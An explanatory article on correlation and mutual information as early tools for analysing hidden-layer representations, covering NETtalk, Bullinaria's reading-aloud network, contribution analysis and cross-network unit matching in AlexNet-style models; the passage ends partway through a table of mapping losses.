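# Correlation and mutual information as early methods for studying what neural networks learn in their hidden layers

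## What correlation and mutual information measure

An artificial neural network uses layers of simple units to turn an input, such as a photograph or a string of letters, into an output, such as the name of an object or a speech sound. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs fit the examples. Nobody specifies what the units in the hidden layers, between the input and the output, should respond to, and training produces no description of what they do respond to. Correlation and mutual information were among the first tools researchers used to find out.

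Correlation and mutual information both measure statistical dependence, which is how closely the value of one variable is related to the value of another. It is harder to determine whether a dependence shows what a network represents, and the answer depends partly on what each measure can and cannot detect.

### Units, activations and representations

A hidden unit is one element of a layer between input and output. For each input it gives one number, its activation. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small filter at every position of the image, which produces a grid of numbers (a channel) instead of a single number. Researchers therefore have to choose what to count as a unit. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, count each channel as one unit and pool its values over all images and positions. The first layer of their networks has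 96 channels of 55 by 55 positions, so it has 96 units.

A unit's activation vector is the list of its outputs for a fixed set of inputs. Placing the activation vectors of all the units in a layer side by side gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria describes this representation geometrically, with each input as a point in a space that has one axis per hidden unit.

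Researchers collect statistics on activations because the weights of a trained network, though open to inspection, are hard to interpret beyond the first layer. In the first layer of an image network, the weights attach directly to the red, green and blue values of the picture, so a researcher can display them as small images. Weights in deeper layers connect to other units instead. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the weights to the machine code of a compiled program. Suppose a unit in the third layer has a weight of 0.8 from unit 17 in the second layer and −0.5 from unit 40. A reader can work out what excites it only by already knowing what units 17 and 40 respond to. There are also too many weights to read. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, a size that occurs in the networks of Li and colleagues, have 16.8 million weights between them.

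Multiplying the weights of successive layers together recovers some of the indirect effects but leaves out the non-linear function in each unit, so the result can be badly misleading. Voss and colleagues describe units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine-texture detectors two layers earlier can excite or inhibit such a unit, depending on the picture. These two effects cancel when the weights are multiplied, so the detectors and the unit appear unconnected.

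Units that take part in several unrelated computations, called "polysemantic" units, are a further difficulty. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* accepts that weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context, but says that polysemantic units make the weights harder to interpret because what each activation contributes varies with the context.

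Comparing two networks by their weights is harder still, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If two units in a layer are swapped along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Unit 12 in one network therefore need not correspond to unit 12 in another.

Activations avoid much of this because the researcher knows the inputs and can see how the unit responded to them. But every number calculated from activations depends on both the network and the input set. For example, two units whose activations rise and fall together on photographs of animals may be only weakly related on photographs of buildings.

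### Correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient, here simply "correlation", is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r(X, Y) = mean of (X − mean of X)(Y − mean of Y) / (sd of X × sd of Y)

The numerator is positive when the two variables tend to be above or below their averages together, and negative when they tend to be on opposite sides. Dividing by the standard deviations (sd) removes the units of measurement and keeps the result between −1 and 1. At either extreme, the data points lie exactly on a straight line. The correlation is also the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors after each vector's own mean has been subtracted from it. A unit that gives the same number for every input has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with anything is undefined.

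### Entropy and mutual information

Mutual information rests on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable with separate values x, each with probability p(x),

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable with three equally likely values has log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and a variable that never changes has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

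I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

The second form compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were independent. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Mutual information is the same in both directions, is never negative, and cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. It has no sign, so it does not show whether two units rise together or one falls as the other rises.

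Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger stress in *Estimating Mutual Information* that mutual information is zero if and only if the two variables are strictly independent. Correlation can be zero even when one variable determines the other. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X squared, then X determines Y. The mean of X is 0 and the mean of Y is 2/3, and the three possible cases are as follows:

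| X | Y | p(x, y) | p(x) p(y) | log₂ of their ratio | X × (Y − 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.585 | −1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1.585 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.585 | 1/3 |

The last column averages to zero, so the covariance and the correlation are both 0. The column of logarithms averages to 0.918, so the mutual information is 0.918 bits. The subtraction gives the same result. X has 1.585 bits of entropy, and knowing Y leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its sign in two cases out of three, or 0.667 bits on average, and 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918.

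As with the texture boundary, a unit that responds to a contrast in either direction can have a correlation near zero with a unit that registers the direction, even if the first depends strongly on the second.

When X and Y jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their correlation r determines their mutual information exactly, at −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. A correlation of 0.3 then corresponds to 0.07 bits, 0.6 to 0.32 bits and 0.9 to 1.20 bits. In the study of a network, mutual information can therefore add to correlation only if the activations depart from this distribution, and how much they do has to be measured.

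### What leaves each measure unchanged

Adding a constant to a variable or multiplying it by a positive number does not change its correlation with another variable. Multiplying it by a negative number changes only the correlation's sign. This helps when comparing hidden units, since one unit may run from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 50 while both respond to the same thing. Li and colleagues say they chose correlation because it does not depend on scale. Other transformations do change the correlation, even one as mild as squaring the activation of a unit that is never negative.

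Unlike correlation, mutual information is unchanged by any invertible transformation of either variable, meaning any that can be undone without loss. For discrete variables, such a transformation only renames the rows or columns of the probability table. For continuous variables, Kraskov and colleagues show that the transformation's stretching factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, and cancel.

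The example above shows how much the two invariances differ. Swapping the values 0 and 1 of X, with Y left as it is, changes the correlation from 0 to −0.87, but the mutual information stays at 0.918 bits.

Whether that stability is an advantage depends on the question. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treat a whole layer as one variable and use mutual information to describe it without depending on which unit encodes what. They also say that this invariance has a serious drawback. For a deterministic function, mutual information does not depend on how complicated the function is, so randomly shuffling the inputs leaves the value unchanged even though similar pictures are no longer treated similarly. A layer that separates cats and dogs into two neat groups and a layer that scatters them in a pattern only a very large lookup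 table could sort out may have identical mutual information with the label, though most people would hesitate to say that the two layers represent the animals equally well.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose that Z depends on X only by way of Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

According to the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. In a network where each layer receives its input only from the layer before, neither information about the input nor information about the correct label can increase from one layer to the next. For example, the last hidden layer of an image classifier cannot hold more information about what is in the picture than the pixels do.

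Mutual information with the label cannot increase from one layer to the next, even in a network that recognises what is in pictures. The network discards some information and rearranges the rest, and mutual information reflects only what is discarded. Correlation with the label can increase from layer to layer, and an increase is one sign of rearrangement. For example, if Y = X² and X is distributed symmetrically around zero, X has zero correlation with Y, but a unit that squares X has a correlation of 1 with Y.

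The inequality applies to whole layers. A single unit late in the network may well carry more information about the label than any single early unit, because it can combine information that was spread across many early units.

### Estimating mutual information

A researcher can compute the correlation between two activation vectors directly, because the formula uses only averages. The result will be noisy if there are few inputs, but the researcher has no choices to make. The formula for mutual information uses probabilities, and because activations are continuous numbers that rarely repeat exactly, the researcher must first estimate their distribution.

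The oldest way to estimate mutual information is binning, which divides the range of each variable into intervals, counts the samples that fall into each interval and each combination of intervals, and treats the fractions of samples as probabilities. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for instance, divided the output of each unit into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1.

Kraskov and colleagues trace the errors of this method to two sources. Intervals of finite width blur the distribution, and counts from a finite sample only approximate probabilities. For a given number of samples, narrowing the intervals reduces the first error but increases the second. For example, if 1,000 samples are drawn from two independent variables, the true mutual information is 0. With a single interval for each variable, the estimate is also 0, but it would be 0 for any two variables. With intervals so narrow that each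 sample is alone in its row and column, the estimate is log₂ 1,000, or nearly 10 bits. For well-behaved distributions, the binned estimate approaches the true value, but only if the number of samples goes to infinity before the width of the intervals shrinks.

The number of possible joint states grows rapidly with the number of units in a layer. Twelve units with 30 bins each have about 5 × 10¹⁷. Two units have only 900, which caps the layer's measured entropy at 9.8 bits however much information it really carries. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) states that the general limit is the number of units times the logarithm of the number of bins, and that changing the number of bins therefore changes the result. Units that saturate, like the ones Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, have a natural range to divide into bins. Rectified linear units, which pass positive sums through unchanged, have no upper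 limit, and for these *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes bins that follow the distribution of the activity.

Kraskov and colleagues estimate mutual information without bins. For each sample, their estimator finds the distance to its nearest (or k-th nearest) neighbour in X and Y together, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in X alone and in Y alone. Low counts indicate a strong dependence. The resolution is finer where the data are dense, and they report good results with fewer than 30 points. The choice of method is still open, though. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026), a work on mechanical systems, describes it as unclear which binning scheme has the least bias, and uses the nearest-neighbour estimator as a compromise between complexity and accuracy.

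A better estimator cannot help when the true mutual information between input and layer stays constant during training. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that if the units' functions are also strictly increasing, such as the S-shaped ones, practically any setting of the weights gives different inputs different activations, if only in a late decimal place. Each layer therefore identifies its input perfectly. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information is 12 bits at every layer, before and after training. With continuous inputs, it is infinite. A binned estimate can therefore change during training only because the activations fall into the bins differently, which may still be worth knowing but is not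 a change in mutual information.

Mutual information has also been used as a training objective. In *Self-organization in a perceptual network*, Linsker (1988) proposed that a layer should learn to preserve as much information about its input as possible. Becker and Hinton (1992), in *Self-organizing neural network that discovers surfaces in random-dot stereograms*, trained a network to maximise the mutual information between two of its outputs. The studies discussed here instead use mutual information to analyse networks that are already trained.

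### What researchers compare with what

The simplest comparison is between two units. Each unit's activation on a given input is a single number, so correlation and mutual information both apply directly. A high value suggests that two units in the same network do much the same job, or that two networks run on the same inputs have learned the same detector. Li and colleagues collect these values in a table with a row for each unit of one network and a column for each unit of the other, which is 96 by 96 for their first layer.

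Comparing two layers is harder. Their matrices share rows because the inputs are the same, but their columns have no natural pairing and may differ in number. Correlation therefore has to be extended, for example to canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sums of units in each layer that correlate most strongly. Mutual information is already defined for whole layers, but estimating it can take a very large amount of data. Goldfeld and colleagues add random noise to each unit so that the mutual information is finite and can vary. They report that the number of samples needed for a good estimate of the entropies involved grows exponentially with the number of units.

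The remaining comparison is between activations and a variable from outside the network, usually a class label such as the object in a picture or the sound that a letter stands for. Labels such as "cat" and "lorry" have no numerical order, so they must be recoded before correlation can be used, for example as 1 for cat and 0 for everything else. Mutual information can be calculated from the categories directly. It is also more reliable here than with the network's input, because a label has limited entropy, at most 9.97 bits for 1,000 classes, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) concludes that a suitable estimator can come close to the true value.

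Even an accurately measured correlation or mutual information can be misinterpreted. If most of the dogs in a set of photographs stand on grass, a unit that responds to grass will have high correlation and high mutual information with the label "dog".

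## Networks that read words aloud: the analyses of 1987 to 1997

Reading English aloud is a good task for testing methods of analysis, because linguists know the rules of pronunciation and can list many of the exceptions. If a network reads correctly, an analysis of its hidden layer ought to reveal both the rules and the exceptions. Much of the early work used NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to convert spelling into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987).

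### NETtalk

NETtalk reads text through a window seven letters wide, moving one letter at a time. At each step, the network gives the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on each side as context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 in all. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units that represent stress and features of the phoneme, such as whether it is voiced.

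Mutual information played a small part in the network's design. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose a narrow window of letters partly because earlier measurements had shown that nearby letters provide much of the information about how to pronounce the middle one. They used a geometric method instead to analyze the hidden layer.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network that gave the correct phoneme 95% of the time on 1,000 common words. Each input strongly activated about 20% of the hidden units. A few units had an obvious function (one responded only to vowels), but most were involved in more than one regularity, so the researchers looked at the layer as a whole. They took each letter-to-sound correspondence in the training words, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", and averaged each hidden unit's activation over all its occurrences. That gave 79 lists of 80 averages. They then arranged the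 lists in a tree using hierarchical clustering, which merges the two closest lists, then the next closest pair of lists or groups, and so on until one group remains.

The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Among the vowels, correspondences that shared a letter tended to be close together, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with completely different weights, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units in different networks that had the same function. The trees for the three networks still matched, apart from details.

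Rosenberg (1987) introduced correlation to these analyses in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*. He used a version of the network with one output unit per phoneme, averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes over 1,000 words new to the network, and calculated Pearson's r between the averages for every pair of phonemes. He calculated r across the 80 hidden units, not across inputs, so a value near 1 means that two phonemes produce the same pattern of activity in the layer. Clustering on 1 − r again separated the vowels from nearly all the consonants, but this time the vowels grouped by tongue position, first front or back and then high or low, and the consonants grouped by the letter that usually spells them.

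The two studies' findings on consonants therefore conflict, possibly because the networks coded their outputs differently. The original network's output units stood for features of articulation, so similar consonants shared units, whereas Rosenberg's network had a separate unit for each phoneme.

The result for vowels is more striking, because nothing in the training of Rosenberg's network referred to the tongue. He reduced the correlations between ten vowels to three underlying factors, which predicted the textbook values for both the place and the height of the tongue with a correlation of 0.96. He then counted how often each vowel is spelt with each letter in the dictionary and put these percentages through much the same analysis, without using the network. They predicted place with a correlation of 0.95 and height with a correlation of 0.79, although with only ten vowels the fit for height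 was not statistically significant. In English, vowels that the mouth forms in similar ways tend to share spellings. Most of the structure found in the hidden layer was therefore already in the training data, so it is weak evidence that the network had learned anything about articulation beyond which sounds share letters.

### Clustering and the exceptions

Bullinaria's network allowed a harder test of these methods. It has a window of 13 letters, a hidden layer of 300 units and two sets of 38 output units, with one unit per phoneme in each set, so that a letter such as "x" can produce two sounds. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including the irregular ones, and got 98.8% of 166 made-up words right. Since the network handles the exceptions correctly, any analysis that finds no trace of them in its hidden layer must be flawed.

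The 300 units were about ten times as many as the task needed. Bullinaria wanted to model how brain damage affects reading, so the network had to get worse gradually as it lost units, without failing at the loss of a single one. The extra units also affected the statistics considerably.

Clustering averages worked about as well as it had for NETtalk. The tree for the 65 main letter-to-phoneme correspondences grouped vowels with vowels, consonants with consonants and silent letters together, with a few oddities. Bullinaria then clustered 72 individual instances of the vowel "i". The tree separated the short sound of "tint" from the long sound of "gibe", but it put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". Words in "-ind" that have the long vowel, such as "grind", were grouped together but in the wrong high-level cluster. A reader of the tree would wrongly conclude that the network had learned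 that a final "e" lengthens the vowel but had missed the exceptions.

Averages can also hide poor clustering. For words with the letter "o", the average points for the different pronunciations lay closer to one another than to the words they summarised. The NETtalk trees show only averages, so they may look tidier than the activations they are based on.

The problem with "give" comes from the measure of distance. Euclidean distance counts all 300 hidden units equally, but the output layer multiplies each activation by a weight. Two words that share most of their letters presumably activate most hidden units similarly, and a difference in a few heavily weighted units is then enough to change the phoneme while hardly changing the distance. The distances also vary little. Among the "i" words they averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and Bullinaria remarks that clustering makes little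 sense when the points are so evenly spread. Reducing the hidden layer to 30 units did not bring the exceptions into the right clusters.

### Principal components

One way to look at 300 dimensions is to keep only the two or three along which the points vary most. Principal component analysis starts from the covariance matrix of the hidden units,

S_ij = Σ (P_i − mean of P_i)(P_j − mean of P_j)

where P_i is the activation of unit i and the sum runs over all the inputs. Each entry is the covariance of two units, up to a constant factor. The eigenvectors of this matrix are a new set of axes at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the amount of variance along it. The first principal component is the axis with the largest eigenvalue.

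In Bullinaria's network the first three components held 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance. Each is far above the 0.33% expected if the variance were spread evenly over 300 axes, but a plot on these three still leaves out 76% of it. Two components were enough to separate the averages for vowels, consonants and silent letters, but "give" and the "-ind" words still appeared in the wrong place. With 30 hidden units the first three components held 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%, which Bullinaria considers only a slight improvement.

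He also tried multi-dimensional scaling, which arranges points on a flat plot so that the order of the distances between them matches the order in the full space as closely as possible. For the "i" words, this gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with the original distances, up from 0.83 with two principal components, and the exceptions moved to the edges of their clusters. The method became unreliable for larger sets of words.

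Keeping more components would not fully solve the problem, because a unit may vary widely from word to word and still have little effect on the output if its outgoing weights are small.

### Discriminant analysis and the random groups

In discriminant analysis, the researcher first divides the words into groups, here those with a long "i" and those with a short one, and then looks for the weighted sum of hidden units that best separates them. Each choice of weights defines a direction in the space of hidden units and gives every word a single number, its projection. The total spread S of these projections is the spread B between the group averages plus the spread W within the groups. The method chooses the weights that maximize the ratio B/S.

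The ratio B/S is 0 when the groups have the same average projection, and 1 when the groups differ but all the words within each group have the same projection. With two groups, B/S equals the square of the correlation between the projection and a label that is 1 for long and 0 for short, so discriminant analysis searches for the combination of units that correlates most strongly with the label.

Bullinaria first ran it on 160 words and obtained B/S = 1.0000. He then assigned the same words to two groups at random, ran it again, and obtained the same ratio.

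This happens because 300 units give the researcher 300 weights to choose, while 160 words impose only 160 conditions on them. Unless the activations are unusually redundant, some set of weights will give exactly 1 for every word in one group and 0 for every word in the other, however the researcher divides them. The words only have to produce different patterns of activation, even if those patterns contain nothing about pronunciation.

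Using all 511 examples in the training data (239 long and 272 short) gave a ratio of 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones. The second figure is close to the ratio expected for random labels, which is the number of units divided by one less than the number of examples, or 300/510 = 0.59. But the direction that scored 0.98 failed to classify words outside the training set, including words that the network pronounced correctly.

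Bullinaria therefore generated 14,766 words and non-words by combining 58 sets of opening consonants with four spellings of the vowel and 58 sets of closing consonants, with or without a final "e". On these the ratio fell to 0.83 and the groups overlapped, with 3,828 short-vowel examples lying below the highest long-vowel one. The mismatch arises partly because discriminant analysis favors tight groups, which the network does not require. Once a word is well inside the correct region, the output unit's S-shaped function is almost flat, so moving the word further in barely changes the output.

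He next adjusted the weights step by step until all 14,766 examples fell on the correct side, which lowered B/S to 0.73. The words closest to the dividing line matched very poorly with those that had the least decisive outputs, although the two should have matched if the network used this direction. The same procedure could find a direction that perfectly divided the training examples into random groups, with a ratio of 0.49. This was also expected, because a flat boundary can almost always separate points into arbitrary groups when the number of points is less than about twice the number of dimensions, and here there were 511 points against a limit of about 600.

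With 30 hidden units, the random groups could no longer be separated, but the true groups still could. Chance would now give a ratio of only about 0.06 on 511 examples, and the limit for arbitrary groupings drops to around 60 points. Success in the smaller network was therefore evidence about what the network had learned. Researchers who probe language models now run a similar check with arbitrary labels, called a control task.

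### Reading the output weights

Bullinaria, in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, a 1994 paper on the same network, concludes that clustering, principal components, multi-dimensional scaling and discriminant analysis "cannot be reliably used" for it. The remedy is to stop searching for directions and take the ones that the network has learned. For each phoneme j, the output unit computes

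D_j = Σ W_ij P_i − θ_j

where W_ij is the weight from hidden unit i, P_i is that unit's activation and θ_j is a threshold, and then passes D_j through the S-shaped function. The weights W_ij for one phoneme are a direction in the space of hidden units, and D_j is a word's position along it. D_j is positive for words that contain the phoneme at that point and negative for the rest. The 38 directions turned out to be nearly at right angles to one another, with a mean angle of 84°.

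The directions for long and short "i" show how inaccurate the earlier directions were. Two unrelated directions in a 300-dimensional space are usually close to 90° apart.

| Hidden units | How the direction was chosen | B/S | Groups fully separated? | Angle to the network's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Discriminant analysis | 0.83 | No | 113° |
| 300 | Step-by-step adjustment | 0.73 | Yes | 63° |
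| 300 | Output weights | 0.72 | Yes | 0° |
| 30 | Discriminant analysis | 0.75 | No | 24° |
| 30 | Step-by-step adjustment | 0.69 | Yes | 3° |

In the large network, the direction the network uses has the lowest ratio of the three. Ranking the directions by their correlation with the label would have put it last. In the small network, step-by-step adjustment came within 3° of the correct direction.

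On a plot of D for long "i" against D for short "i", the exceptions are finally on the correct side. They lie close to the border, as do words such as "hive", which follow the rule but have irregular neighbours. Bullinaria's explanation is that regular words and exceptions push the shared weights in opposite directions during training, so exceptions cross the border last and, unless they are very common, stay near it. In a more realistic model of reaction times, the output builds up more slowly when D is smaller. The model predicts that rare exceptions are slowest, followed by regular words with irregular neighbours and then other regular words, which broadly agrees with experiments on people reading aloud.

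The plots also explain the effects of damage to the network. When Bullinaria multiplied all the weights by a factor below 1, every word drifted in roughly the same direction, and those nearest a border crossed it first. The early errors were therefore mostly on rare exceptions, and they tended to be regularisations, such as pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Patients with surface dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder, make the same kind of mistake. Five of the six forms of damage he tried had this effect. The sixth, which capped the size of the weights, moved words too unevenly for distance from the border to matter. These tests are small forerunners of ablation experiments on modern networks. Their agreement with the plots is not very surprising, since distance from the border is the margin by which the correct phoneme wins.

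D_j is the output before its final transformation, so the two always rank the words in the same order. This makes the method safe, but it also means the method cannot reveal anything in the hidden layer that does not affect the output units.

It also depends on two features of this network. First, each phoneme has its own output unit, and so a single set of weights to examine, whereas the original NETtalk represents a phoneme as a pattern over 26 output units. Second, the only hidden layer feeds the output directly. In a network with several hidden layers, only the last has output weights. Units in earlier layers act through further non-linear units, so no fixed direction in their layer corresponds to a phoneme.

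### Contribution analysis

Sanger proposed a related measure in 1989 that keeps the hidden units separate. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, give his definition of the contribution of a hidden unit to an output unit on a given input. With targets of 0 and 1, it is

contribution = w × a × (2t − 1)

where w is the weight between the two units, a is the hidden unit's activation and t is the correct value of the output. The last factor is 1 or −1, so a contribution is positive when it pushes the output towards the correct value. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8 contributes 0.72 if the output should be 1 and −0.72 if it should be 0. Sanger's argument for the product was that a large weight has little effect if the unit is barely active, and a large activation has little effect if the weight is small.

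He applied it to a small version of NETtalk. The contributions form a three-dimensional array of output units by hidden units by inputs, and he ran principal component analysis on slices of it. A slice for one output unit shows how the hidden units together produce its output, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs that unit contributes to, and for which inputs.

Contributions also directly measure how much a network depends on any one connection. Bullinaria divides each contribution by the total input to the output unit. If the ratio is above 1, removing that connection reverses the sign of the total and so changes the answer. In a simple model he had studied with Nick Chater, the answer for every input depended on at least one such connection when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, and none did once it had more than about 150. Robustness required tens or even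 hundreds of times the minimum. With that many units, discriminant analysis will also separate random groups, so the networks that best survive damage are among the hardest to analyse by searching for directions.

Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, object to two parts of Sanger's procedure. They drop the sign of the target, since a network has no access to the correct answer while producing its own. They also object to running principal component analysis on the correlations between contributions, because this removes the connection weights that Sanger had included. A connection's weight is the same for every input, and correlation ignores the size of constant factors, so the correlation between w₁a₁ and w₂a₂ equals that between a₁ and a₂, apart from its sign. Covariance keeps the weights, because it multiplies the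 covariance of the activations by w₁w₂.

The difference appeared on a standard problem in which a network must tell which of two interlocking spirals a point belongs to. Shultz and colleagues trained three networks that classified all 194 points correctly. Earlier analyses based on correlations had revealed the spirals' symmetry but never distinguished one spiral from the other. With covariances, two components of the first network together separated the spirals except for 11 points on each.

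These networks had 12 to 16 hidden units, each in its own layer, so contribution analysis can evidently handle more than one hidden layer. It could do so here because the training method, cascade-correlation, connects every hidden unit directly to the output as well as to the later layers. Shultz and Elman's definition of a contribution requires a direct connection to the output. In an ordinary deep network, each layer feeds only the next, so only units in the last hidden layer have that connection.

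## Matching single units across independently trained networks

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units with the same function in their three NETtalk networks, even though the hidden layers as a whole grouped the sounds of English in the same way. In 2015 Li and colleagues searched for such units by running two image networks on the same photographs, correlating every unit of one with every unit of the other, and looking for pairs that responded alike. If two networks start from different random weights and still learn the same unit, that unit probably depends more on the task and the data than on chance.

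### The correlation matrix between two networks

Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network follows the design of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected layers. Some of AlexNet's layers were split into two unconnected halves to fit on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this split, so any grouping among the units would have to come from training. The four networks differ only in their random starting weights and perform almost identically, with the top-ranked label correct for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images.

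For each layer, the researchers used the whole validation set to compute a table of correlations between the units of one network and those of another. The diagonal of this table has no special meaning, unlike in a table for a single network, where it contains only ones because each unit is compared with itself. A unit's best match in the other network may be in any column.

A small invented example shows two ways of choosing partners. Networks A and B have three units each, with these correlations:

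| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Semi-matching takes the highest value in each row, so it matches both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2. One-to-one matching uses every unit exactly once and maximises the sum of the correlations. The best of the six possible pairings is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, with a sum of 1.85. Keeping the strongest pair, A1 and B1, gives at most 1.80. One-to-one matching therefore separates A1 from B1 and matches A3 with B3 at a correlation of 0.25, although A3 correlates with B2 at 0.70.

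So a poor one-to-one match may only mean that the unit's best partner was assigned to another unit. Li and colleagues found that the two methods agreed for most of the well-matched units, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. They suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network has six units for human faces and the other has five, one of the six ends up with an almost unrelated partner.

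The result of semi-matching depends on which network it starts from. In the example, every unit of A has a match in B above 0.5, but B3's best match in A is only 0.25.

### How many units have a partner

In conv1, the best correlations were close to 1 and the worst were about 0.3. Li and colleagues also displayed the image patches that excited each unit most, and the best pairs looked like near-perfect counterparts. They then counted the units of the first network that had no partner above 0.5 in the second:

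| Layer | Units | Share with no partner above 0.5 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

Networks with nearly the same accuracy share most of their first-layer units but very few of their conv4 units. The paper describes conv1 and conv5 as the layers with the best average matches, which is hard to reconcile with 75% of units being unmatched in conv5, compared with 37% in conv2.

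A correlation of 0.5 is a generous threshold, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. The study also has no baseline for how strongly unrelated units correlate. With this many images, sampling noise is negligible, but two unrelated units may still correlate because both respond more to high-contrast pictures, and picking the best of 384 candidates makes such a coincidence more likely. A baseline would probably have reduced the number of convincing matches. On the other hand, Li and colleagues compared units only within the same layer, so a conv4 unit whose counterpart is in conv3 counts as unmatched.

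Units that respond to the same thing can also differ greatly in how active they are. In conv2 of the first network, a unit for horizontal lines has an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other networks average about 27. This difference doesn't affect the correlation between units, and the weights of the next layer can compensate for it.

### The check with mutual information

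Because correlation can miss some forms of dependence, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information. They took 60,000 random samples of activations and divided each unit's values into percentile bins, each holding 5% of the samples. Rectified units output exactly zero for many inputs, so they added a special bin for everything up to 10⁻⁶. This gave 21 bins per unit and 441 cells per pair of units, with an average of 136 samples per cell.

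The estimate still has a small upward bias. Even if two units are independent, chance makes the counts slightly uneven, and any unevenness gives a positive mutual information. For N samples in a table of a rows by b columns, the average excess is approximately

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The numerator is the number of cells that can still vary once the row and column totals are fixed. For this study it gives

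(21 − 1)(21 − 1) / (2 × 60,000 × ln 2) = 400 / 83,178 ≈ 0.005 bits

The estimated bias of 0.005 bits is negligible compared with the 0.21 bits of mutual information between two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 samples, the bias would have been 0.29 bits, more than the mutual information of such a pair. The true bias is probably smaller than 0.005 bits, because a unit that is often zero leaves several of its lower percentile bins empty.

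Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same under mutual information, and Li and colleagues conclude that correlation is an adequate measure of how similar two units are. This evidence mainly covers cases where the two measures could hardly disagree, because the best pairs have correlations near 1, and variables that lie almost on a straight line also have high mutual information. The measures can disagree on pairs with low correlation. The paper does not report how many of the 17% of conv1 units without a partner gain one under mutual information, which would be more informative. Li and colleagues do compare the eight worst matches and call the results qualitatively the same, but the examples come from conv1 and conv2. It is still unclear whether correlation is adequate in conv4, where it leaves nearly all units unmatched.

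If the measures did disagree, mutual information would not always be the better measure for matching units. Suppose one unit responds to edges lighter on the left and another to edges lighter on the right. Let Z be the signed contrast, with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and let the units output max(Z, 0) and max(−Z, 0). The two units are never active together. Their correlation is −0.47, so a search for the highest correlation would never pair them. Their mutual information is exactly 1 bit, as much as two Gaussian variables have at a correlation of 0.87. Matching by mutual information could therefore pair a unit with its opposite, which would not help a researcher looking for units that do the same job.

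### Predicting one unit from several

A unit with no single counterpart may still be a mixture of several units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear mapping that predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of another. The mapping minimises

sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of the absolute weights

The second term is a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. With λ = 0 the mapping can use every unit, and as λ grows it has to make do with fewer. The losses after 4,500 training steps were as follows:

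| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 |
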